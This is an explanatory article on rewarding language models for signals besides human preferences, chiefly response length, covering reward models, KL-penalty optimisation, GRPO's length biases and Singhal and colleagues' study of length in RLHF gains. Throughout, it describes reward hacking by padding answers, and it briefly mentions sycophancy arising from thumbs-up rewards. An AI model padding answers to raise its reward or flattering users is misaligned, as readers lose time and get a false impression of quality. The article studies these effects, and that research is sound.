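# Rewarding Response Length and Other Non-Preference Signals in Language Model Training

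## What can a language model be rewarded for besides human preferences?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities learned from a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a scorer gives each of the model's answers to prompts a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known scorer is based on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, but anything a program can turn into a number can serve as a reward, such as how many words an answer has, whether it follows a template, whether the user clicked a heart under it, or whether its final figure matches the answer key. Length is the most troublesome of these. It is easy to measure and good answers are often long, but a model can always make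 an answer longer without improving it.

Suppose someone asks why salt melts ice on a road. One answer explains it correctly in 80 words. Another takes 240 words to give the same explanation, because it restates the question, makes the point twice and closes with a summary, none of which adds new information.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set out its classic form. The developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it on example answers. They then collect preference data, which are records of people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. They fit a reward model to these records so that it can give any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model,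 now called the policy, to earn high scores. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this last step, called the reference policy, for comparison.

Getting from "this one is better" to a score takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by supposing that a rater perceives each answer's worth with some random error added. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

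P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change it. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 100 raters compare the two road-salt answers and 60 pick the long one, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4. A well-fitted reward model therefore scores the long answer about 0.4 points above the short one, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing it.

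Next comes the optimisation. The policy should maximise

average reward − beta × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. This KL penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it was fitted to. The coefficient beta sets how expensive it is to move, and at a low beta even a slight reward for length can change the outputs a great deal.

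PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is one of several algorithms that optimise this objective. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction, and PPO makes answers more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch of answers can change the policy much.

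GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group is just the two road-salt answers, with rewards 0 and 0.4, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, so the short answer gets an advantage of −1 and the long one +1. A gap of 0.04 would give the same advantages. Real groups are larger, often 16 answers, and a small gap has little effect when other gaps in the group are large. But when the answers are otherwise about equally good, a slight preference for length in the reward can supply most of the training signal.

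Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights. It samples N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so with these two candidates the user always gets the 240-word answer, even if its score is only slightly higher. DPO (direct preference optimisation) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference policy, and trains directly on the preference pairs without sampling new answers.

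### Signals that need no comparisons

The training steps after the reward model is fitted work with any score, so other signals are easy to add. These signals fall into three kinds.

A property reward comes from a measurable feature of the output itself. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists format rewards, typically 1 for the right structure and 0 or −1 otherwise, and length rewards, which may favour a target length or brevity. Repetition is another such feature. Some developers use only property rewards in the reinforcement learning stage. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), the reward for a chatbot that plays characters is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, on format, length and diversity, so a reply that fails any one of them scores zero. If such a system capped replies at 150 words, the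 short road-salt answer would score 1 and the long one 0. A dull or mistaken reply of 80 words would also score 1.

Implicit user feedback comes from what people do with an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mentions whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the person returns the following day, but uses heart reactions as its signal. Nobody can compute this score for the road-salt answers in advance, because a reader in a hurry might react to the short one and a reader who takes length as a sign of care might react to the long one. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI used explicit thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists these ratings among the changes that may together have made the model too eager to please.

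The third kind of reward is based on a checkable outcome. A program compares a mathematical answer with the key, or runs submitted code against tests. For the road-salt question, it could check for the required fact that salt lowers the freezing point of water. Both answers contain it, so both score 1. Under GRPO, neither then scores above the group's mean, so this reward doesn't push the policy towards either the short answer or the long one.

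Developers often combine these with preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a final training stage that used every sort of reward except user behaviour. Mathematics, code and logic problems received a rule-based reward for correctness and format, while general prompts received a score from reward models. Another term rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This term slightly lowered the model's performance on DeepSeek's own tests, but the developers kept it because people found the result easier to read.

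### Why developers want them, and what they leave out

The most obvious reason to reward a model with a rule is cost. A rule needs no annotators, while preference data must be labeled by people or by a strong model in their place, and DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness reward model alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that a program returns the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost, without a second model to run. A program also lets developers reason about what they are training the model to do, which is hard with a learned score.

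Another worry is that a model can exploit learned scores during training. DeepSeek found neural reward models vulnerable to this in long training runs, so it did not use them for reasoning tasks. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards on general prompts only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) rate the risk of exploitation as medium for learned rewards and low for rule-based ones.

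That low rating seems right for a comparison with an answer key, but it does not apply to every rule. A word counter always gets the number of words right, yet a policy can still satisfy it with padding. A measurement can be consistent and take little compute without capturing what developers want.

Every reward here is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers reward because it tends to accompany what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from their true worth, which nobody observes. Human comparisons are proxies too, since they reduce accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities to one number. When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess earns as much as a proof. A reward based on users clicking a heart misses everyone who read the answer and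 didn't click.

A misspecified reward may do little harm until a policy is strongly optimised for it. Wang and colleagues argue that early in training, a high score usually goes with real quality. Later, the policy produces kinds of text that were rare when the scorer was built, and surface features can then dominate the score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. If training makes the policy give the 240-word road-salt answer every time, its reward rises by up to 0.4 but its readers learn nothing more. Some stricter definitions of reward hacking require actual harm, so this example would meet them only if the readers' lost time counts as harm.

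*How2Everything* (2026) reports on models trained to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference text. Without the length reward, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 on the project's benchmark and averaged 149 tokens. With the reward, it scored 48.6 and averaged 97 tokens, almost exactly the length of the references. The paper treats the longer outputs as verbosity hacking. This may well be right, but the two scores alone are not enough to show it, because longer instructions may also leave out fewer steps.

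Length bias needs a careful definition because of the same difficulty. It is a scorer's tendency to rate an answer higher because it is longer, when the content is equal. A scorer that rates long answers higher because they cover more does not have this bias, even if its scores rise just as steeply with length. The road-salt pair shows the bias only because we assume that the extra words add nothing.

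### How length gets into the reward

Developers sometimes reward length on purpose, and did so long before anyone fine-tuned a language model on human comparisons. A neural translation system scores a candidate translation by adding the logarithms of its word probabilities. These logarithms are never positive, so adding a word can't raise the total, and a system that overestimates the chance of stopping early may rank a truncated sentence first. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a more thorough search made this worse because it found more short, high-scoring candidates. When the search kept 1,000 candidates at each step, their Russian-English system produced translations 0.31 times as long as the correct ones, and 37.3% of its outputs were empty.

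Their remedy was a fixed reward for every word:

new score = old score + gamma × number of words

The length ratio rose from 0.31 to 1.02, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 3.7 to 25.7. The reward changed which translation the search selected but did not change the translation model. Murray and Chiang credit earlier systems with the idea, going back to Och and Ney in 2002. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, lists it under its older name, "word penalty", although it rewards each word. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to train a language model on human choices, came 17 years after Och and Ney's work.

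Murray and Chiang tuned gamma against human translations, raising it when the output ran short and lowering it when the output ran long, so the reward had a natural stopping point. Chatbot developers mostly lack such a reference, and there is none for the road-salt question. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a chatbot for length alone to see how much of RLHF's benefit length could account for, and they had to pick a target length by trial. Their reward is 1 − |length/target − 1|, with length measured in tokens. If we count words instead and set the target at 200, the short answer earns 0.4 and the long one 0.8.

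Length can also earn reward by accident. If longer answers won somewhat more often in the preference data, a reward model fitted to those data can learn to use length to predict the winner. The long road-salt answer got its 0.4 this way, though no line of code referred to length. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the lengthening in their experiments to the reward model. DeepSeek tried to prevent the problem by keeping chosen and rejected answers comparable in length across its helpfulness data.

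Growth in output length is a reason to check for length bias but doesn't prove it, since outputs can grow without it. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, trained only on correctness and format, wrote increasingly long solutions because longer work solved more problems. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a similar rise during preference training, mostly in the private reasoning that the reward model never scored.

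Developers also penalise length. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a penalty built into the preference reward. NVIDIA's version gives the shortest answer in a group a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0. It then subtracts the group's average weight from each answer's weight and adds half the result to that answer's reward. With two answers, the shorter one gains 0.25 and the longer one loses 0.25. For example, the reward model, which here grades from 1 to 5, might give the shorter answer 3.0 and the longer one 3.4. The totals would then be 3.25 and 3.15, so training would reinforce the shorter answer instead of the longer one.

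*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such reversals happen by applying a related penalty to stored groups of answers. With finely graded quality scores, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% when the same scores were reduced to pass or fail. The researchers consider these reversals harmful because they think quality should decide which answers training reinforces. In the road-salt pair, however, the reversal corrects an error, because the extra 0.4 rewarded padding. A developer who sees scores of 3.0 and 3.4 in a real training run does not know whether the difference reflects padding or better quality.

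## Why can a small reward for length change outputs so much?

The reward model gave the longer road-salt answer an extra 0.4 points. Whether that is a little or a lot depends on beta, the price of moving away from the reference policy. The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for language models:

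new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two answers, so a reward gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds in favour of the long answer by exp(0.4/beta). This factor is about 55 at a beta of 0.1 and about 485 million at a beta of 0.02. If the reference policy writes the two answers equally often, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 writes the long one 98% of the time. Korbak and colleagues show that with no KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, which for a length reward are the longest the system allows.

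### A model that stops one time in a hundred

If the reward gives a fixed amount a for every token, the formula multiplies the probability of an n-token answer by exp(sn), where s = a/beta, apart from the constant Z.

Take a model that stops with probability 0.01 after each token, whatever it has written so far. It produces an n-token answer with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1), and its mean length is 100 tokens. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(sn) gives another model of the same kind, in which the chance of continuing is 0.99 × e^s instead of 0.99. This is a case of a general result in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026): for certain families of distributions, a reward of the matching linear form changes the parameter but not the family. The new mean is

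mean length = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × e^s)

| s | Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.99% | 50 |
| 0 | 1.00% | 100 |
| 0.002 | 0.80% | 125 |
| 0.005 | 0.50% | 199 |
| 0.009 | 0.10% | 953 |
| 0.01005 or more | – | no finite value |

At s = 0.005, the chance of continuing rises from 0.99 to about 0.995. This change is tiny at any one token, but it halves the chance of stopping and so doubles the length. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. With a beta of 0.02, an s of 0.005 means a reward of 0.01 points per 100 tokens, so the 99 extra tokens add about 0.010 points. The divergence over the whole answer is 0.30 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms), so the penalty subtracts only 0.006 points.

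When s exceeds 0.01005, which is −ln(0.99), each extra token raises the weight of an answer faster than the model's chance of stopping lowers it. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, in general, the formula yields a proper optimum only if the average of exp(reward/beta) under the reference policy is finite. This always holds when the reward has an upper bound or the set of possible outputs is finite. A context limit, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle, makes the set finite, so a real system does have an optimum, but a strong length reward moves that optimum close to the limit. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and s is 0.02, the model's mean length is about 3,950 tokens, and the limit cuts off half of its answers.

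The road-salt scores are well inside this range. A lead of 0.4 points for 160 extra words is 0.0025 points per word. If the score kept rising at that rate and we treat each word as one token, beta would have to exceed about 0.25 for this model to have a finite mean length.

Best-of-N depends even less on the size of the reward, because it uses only the ranking of the answers. If 16 answers from this model score equally except for a tiny length bonus, best-of-16 returns the longest, which averages about 337 tokens.

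### What the toy model leaves out

Real models do not stop at a constant rate. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examined 100 generated answers to each of 1,000 prompts. An exponential distribution, the continuous version of the toy model, fitted the lengths for only 10.7% of the prompts. The real distributions had heavy tails, meaning that very long answers were much more common than an exponential distribution predicts. The paper attributes this to differences between answers in the chance of stopping. For example, a model halfway through a block of structured data is very unlikely to stop before the closing bracket. If enough answers have very low stopping rates, the probability of exceeding n tokens falls only as a power of n.

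With a power-law tail and no context limit, the threshold falls to zero, so there is no finite optimum for any positive s, however small. This is because an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. For every heavy-tailed reward, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score, which here would be an extremely long answer. A context limit weakens this effect, because exp(sn) stays close to 1 at every allowed length when s is much smaller than one over the limit.

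The toy model also leaves out content, so it overstates the effect of a length reward in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with a beta of 0.02, and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens. At that largest penalty, s is −4, and the toy model would write barely more than one token. The real model's answers shortened from 204 tokens to 170. A reward model presumably gives a one-token answer a very low score, which works against the penalty, and 600 training steps may not bring a policy close to its optimum. The formula gives which way the reward pushes length and where training would end if it ran to completion.

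### Answers of equal length

If the reward depends only on length, two 150-token answers get the same factor, exp(reward/beta), so their relative probabilities at the optimum are the same as in the reference policy. Training changes how often each length occurs, but the 150-token answers are no better than before.

Rewarding length can still improve quality if the reference policy's longer answers were already better. Suppose the reference policy writes 80-word answers 70% of the time and gets 60% of them right, and writes 240-word answers 30% of the time and gets 80% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 66%. A length reward with an s of about 0.0106 per word would reverse the two shares and raise accuracy to 74%, although accuracy at each length would be unchanged. The experiment in which Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone can be read the same way. At the optimum, any improvement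 would come from a shift toward longer answers that were already better under the reference policy. This may not hold if training stops early, because an update that makes long answers more likely also changes weights that the model uses for everything else.

The same cancellation occurs when developers add a length term to a preference reward. Among answers of equal length, the preference reward alone decides.

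### Features that nobody named

Lengthening answers also changes whatever tends to come with length. If the reference policy writes one caveat per 50 tokens on average, raising the mean length from 100 tokens to 125 raises the average number of caveats from 2 to 2.5, though nobody rewarded caveats. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact rule. They were studying how models come to agree with users' false beliefs, but the rule applies to other features too:

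change in a feature's average = Cov(feature, exp(reward/beta)) / Z

The covariance is over the reference policy's answers to a prompt. For a weak reward, a feature's average changes by approximately Cov(feature, reward)/beta. If the reward is *a* per token, this equals *s* × Cov(feature, length), where *s* = *a*/beta. A positive *s* therefore raises every feature that increases with length and lowers every feature that decreases with it, and a penalty does the opposite. A feature that never varies in the reference policy's answers has zero covariance with the reward, so it does not change. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding rule for best-of-N, in which a power of the answer's reward rank replaces the exponential.

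The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as s grows. In the toy model, where length has a variance of 9,900, it predicts a mean length of 120 tokens at s = 0.002, and the true value is 125. At s = 0.005 it predicts 150, and the true value is 199. A strong reward can even move a property in the opposite direction from a weak one, because the exponential gives more and more weight to the longest responses. If accuracy rises with length up to 500 tokens and falls after that, a weak length reward could raise accuracy while a strong one lowered it.

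Lamparth and colleagues work through a case where features are normally distributed and the reward is linear, which makes the approximation exact at any strength. In that case, removing a reward for length moves each correlated feature by its covariance with length, multiplied by the size of the removed reward and divided by beta. In their Llama experiment, the length penalty also made answers more confident and less accurate, which is an example of bias substitution.

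### Linear, capped and target-length rewards

A linear reward pays the same for the thousandth token as for the first. A capped reward stops paying at a chosen length. A target-length reward, such as the one Singhal and colleagues used, pays up to the target and then takes points away at the same rate. Applied to the model that stops one time in a hundred, with a cap or target of 300 tokens, they give these means:

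| Shape of the reward | Mean length at s = 0.02 | Mean length as s grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No finite value | No finite value |
| Capped at 300 tokens | 309 | 399 |
| Target of 300 tokens | 246 | 300 |

Even with an arbitrarily strong capped reward, the mean length is only 399 tokens, because the model always reaches the 300-token cap but its chance of stopping then returns to 1% per token. A target-length reward also discourages answers from going beyond 300 tokens, so it controls length most tightly, but it penalises an answer that needs 500.

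Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. It does not guarantee short answers, since a cap of 16,000 tokens is also a bound. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a bounded reward, and length still increased explosively when correct answers earned more for being longer. They also found that a context limit can act as a penalty when the reward depends on the final answer, because a response that runs past the limit may never reach one.

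### How GRPO can lengthen answers without a length reward

The optimum discussed above does not depend on the training algorithm, but GRPO's arithmetic can also change how strongly length counts. As the road-salt pair showed, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies a small reward difference when there is no other difference. *APR* (2026) identifies a common case, in which every sampled answer is correct and the reward subtracts a small penalty for length. The division then cancels the size of the penalty, so a small penalty has as much effect as a large one. *APR* avoids this by training only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

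Mixed groups have a milder version of the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a group with 15 correct answers out of 16, in which correct answers that are longer than average can get negative advantages. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, this happens to any correct answer whose length penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than 0.0625.

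Length can also grow when the reward ignores it completely. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group, so that

weight on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this makes the policy drift towards longer wrong answers. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000. Training pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.001. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an unbiased update would apply the full advantage to every token. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

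Whether outputs get longer or shorter depends on how often the model is wrong. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on correct answers favours shorter outputs, while training only on wrong answers favours longer ones. In the experiments of *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that a hard training set, which produces more wrong answers, increases length until the model can solve most of the questions.

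Liu and colleagues correct the bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length. Their method, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using mathematics questions, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. Outputs grew under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers and maintained its reasoning performance. Since the method removes both divisions at once, the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from length alone. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the method also makes the updates noisier.

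Some PPO implementations have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Papers disagree about how large the effect is. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct ones stayed at 212. The direction fits the theory, but the 5% increase is modest and was measured early in training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also finds that wrong answers are longer after training, in another small Qwen model. This is weak evidence of bias, because wrong answers in the *R²PO* test were already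 longer before training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that computes its updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

*Cliff* (2026) goes further, arguing that GRPO lengthens outputs only when correct answers are longer than wrong ones, so there is no length bias to exploit. Summing the advantages over every token in the group gives this result. But the original GRPO loss first divides each answer's share of the sum by its length, which makes the sum always zero. The argument therefore seems to fit the corrected loss better than the original, which Liu and colleagues criticised.

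## How much of the gain from preference training is added length?

OpenAI ran one of the first large experiments with preference training in 2020. It trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with about 80 contractors judging which of two summaries was better. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the models ended up writing summaries as long as the set-up allowed. The contractors preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the people who wrote the posts 70% of the time, and 65% of the time once OpenAI controlled for length. A model as good as those people would get 50%, so length accounted for 5 points of a 20-point lead.

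Later projects saw the same growth in length, and according to Singhal and colleagues they largely dismissed it as an artefact of PPO. In a study published in October 2023 and revised in July 2024, Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement came from length. On two of their three datasets, it was far more than a quarter. Researchers still cite the study. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, calls it the "cleanest precedent" for a quality gain that turns out to be mostly a length gain.

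### The models and the data

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in early 2023 and which is very weak by the standards of late 2026. Singhal and colleagues started from public versions that other developers had fine-tuned on example answers. They trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a beta of 0.04.

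WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the StackExchange sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that reply is labeled as worse without anyone comparing the two.

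PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Stack answers could not get much longer because the researchers stopped generation at about that length.

Two of the paper's examples show why the added length is hard to interpret. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO. After PPO, it wrote a long paragraph that brought in discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and reached the rather doubtful conclusion that the matter is mostly one of choice and comfort. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the original model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and then discussed all the other options. The second answer is both longer and better, and we can't tell from a win rate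 alone whether it won because of its length or its quality.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward-model scores within each bin. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences:

non-length gain = sum over bins of (bin's share of all answers) × (mean score after − mean score before)

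Suppose a model answers the road-salt question at only two lengths. Before training, 70% of its answers are short and score 1.0, and 30% are long and score 1.4, for an average of 1.12. After training, 20% are short and score 1.05, and 80% are long and score 1.45, for an average of 1.37. The total gain is 0.25, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.05, so the non-length share is 20%. The other 0.20 arose because half of the answers shifted from short to long, and long answers already scored 0.4 higher.

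The real results were these:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with beta raised to 0.12 | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in score came from longer answers. The researchers' plots of the higher-beta runs suggest a similar pattern on WebGPT and RLCD, where scores often rose more with 40 extra tokens than with PPO at a fixed length.

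The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after standard PPO were as short as the original ones, so few length bins contained enough of both to compare. Singhal and colleagues ran the version with the higher beta for this reason. It kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average, and the share of the gain not due to length was 15%. That share is still small, and the total gain was also much smaller, at 0.20. On Stack, the non-length share is probably overstated, since the length limit left PPO little to gain by writing more.

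The measure also attributes to length the effect of anything that comes with it. If a longer answer scores higher because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, the gain from that step counts as a gain from length, so these figures do not establish whether length itself causes the higher scores. They measure what the reward model rewarded, which requires no separate judgment of quality, and do not measure how much readers benefited.

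### Training on length alone

If the learned reward model mostly rewards length, a reward based only on length should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/target − 1|. They kept the rest of the PPO set-up, including the KL penalty. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT the target was also the maximum output length allowed in training, so the policy never lost reward for writing too much.

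For a comparison without training, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. They scored the results with AlpacaFarm, whose 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, chose between two answers to each of 500 prompts. The table gives the average answer length and the win rate against the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
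| PPO with the learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so there is no clear difference between the learned reward models and the length formula on any of the three datasets. The WebGPT reward model was trained on about 18,000 human judgements, yet in this test the policy trained with it did not measurably outperform the one trained with the length formula.

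Comparing the two kinds of policy directly gives less uniform results. In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues report that the length-only policy won 48% of the time against standard PPO on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. The starting model won 42%, 42% and 37% against standard PPO. Length-only training therefore closed most of the gap on WebGPT and RLCD but almost none of it on Stack, although both policies had beaten the starting model equally often there.

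Those Stack figures are hard to reconcile. If all the choices followed one Bradley-Terry scale, win rates of 59% and 58% against the starting model would imply about 51% between the two policies. The shortfall of 8 points is roughly twice the prediction's standard error, so chance might explain it. But Stack is also the dataset where half of the reward gain was unrelated to length, and a policy trained with a reward model that had learned something besides length would be expected to win a direct comparison.

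### Why did shorter answers beat the longest of eight?

On WebGPT, the policy trained with a length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The pattern is stronger on RLCD. This is puzzling because, at the optimum, a length-only reward changes how often each length occurs but not the quality of the answers at that length.

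Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible for the gain. Repetitive or pathological text is improbable under the reference policy, so padding with it incurs a high penalty, and a policy can reach the target length with a lower penalty by writing more descriptively. Their runs without the penalty support this, as answers became longer, at 167 and 163 tokens, but win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Without the penalty, the objective rewards all text of the target length equally, whatever its content.

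This explains why the penalty helps, but not fully why the policy did better than picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model, all of which are plausible under the reference policy. One possible reason is that the longest of eight is an outlier, and an unusually long answer to a given question may well be one in which the model rambled, whereas the trained policy made its typical answer somewhat longer. Another is that 200 steps of PPO stop well short of the optimum, and the updates may have changed how the model writes as well as the length of its answers. The researchers lean towards such a qualitative change. Comparing answers of the same length from the length-only policy and the starting model would help to decide between the two explanations.

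On Stack, every method, including the one that involved no training, produced about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, so there is little difference between them to explain.

### Where the reward models got their preference

The longer answer was preferred in only 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model based only on which answer is longer would score the longer one higher by 0.23 points on WebGPT, 0.39 on Stack and 0.54 on RLCD. However, at a beta of 0.04, even a 0.23-point lead multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300 at the optimum.

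The reward models followed length more closely than these majorities suggest. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and score within each set. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. It was highest on WebGPT even though that dataset had the weakest preference for longer answers.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation measures how consistently scores rise with length, regardless of how steeply. A reward model that had learned only a tiny bonus per token would have a correlation of 1. Learning to score other features lowers the correlation, and the WebGPT model seems to have learned little about them. It picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of held-out pairs, only 6 percentage points more than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The Stack model beat that rule by about 10 points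 and the RLCD model by 17.

To see how this happened, the researchers trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded, for each pair, how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the other's. They call the average of this margin over the last four passes the model's confidence. For most pairs it stayed near zero, which means the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. Where the model was confident, it usually gave the longer answer the higher score, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

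Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred response, may dominate the training. But any model that relies on length would produce the same pattern, whatever the cause, so the pattern is better evidence that models rely on length than of why they do. Singhal and colleagues also ran a more direct test by training new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. The easy pairs may therefore explain a good part of the problem on Stack but very little of it on WebGPT.

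Larger models did not obviously help, since reward models built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only marginally more accurate. DPO also lengthened the answers, by 9 tokens on RLCD, 45 on Stack and 64 on WebGPT.

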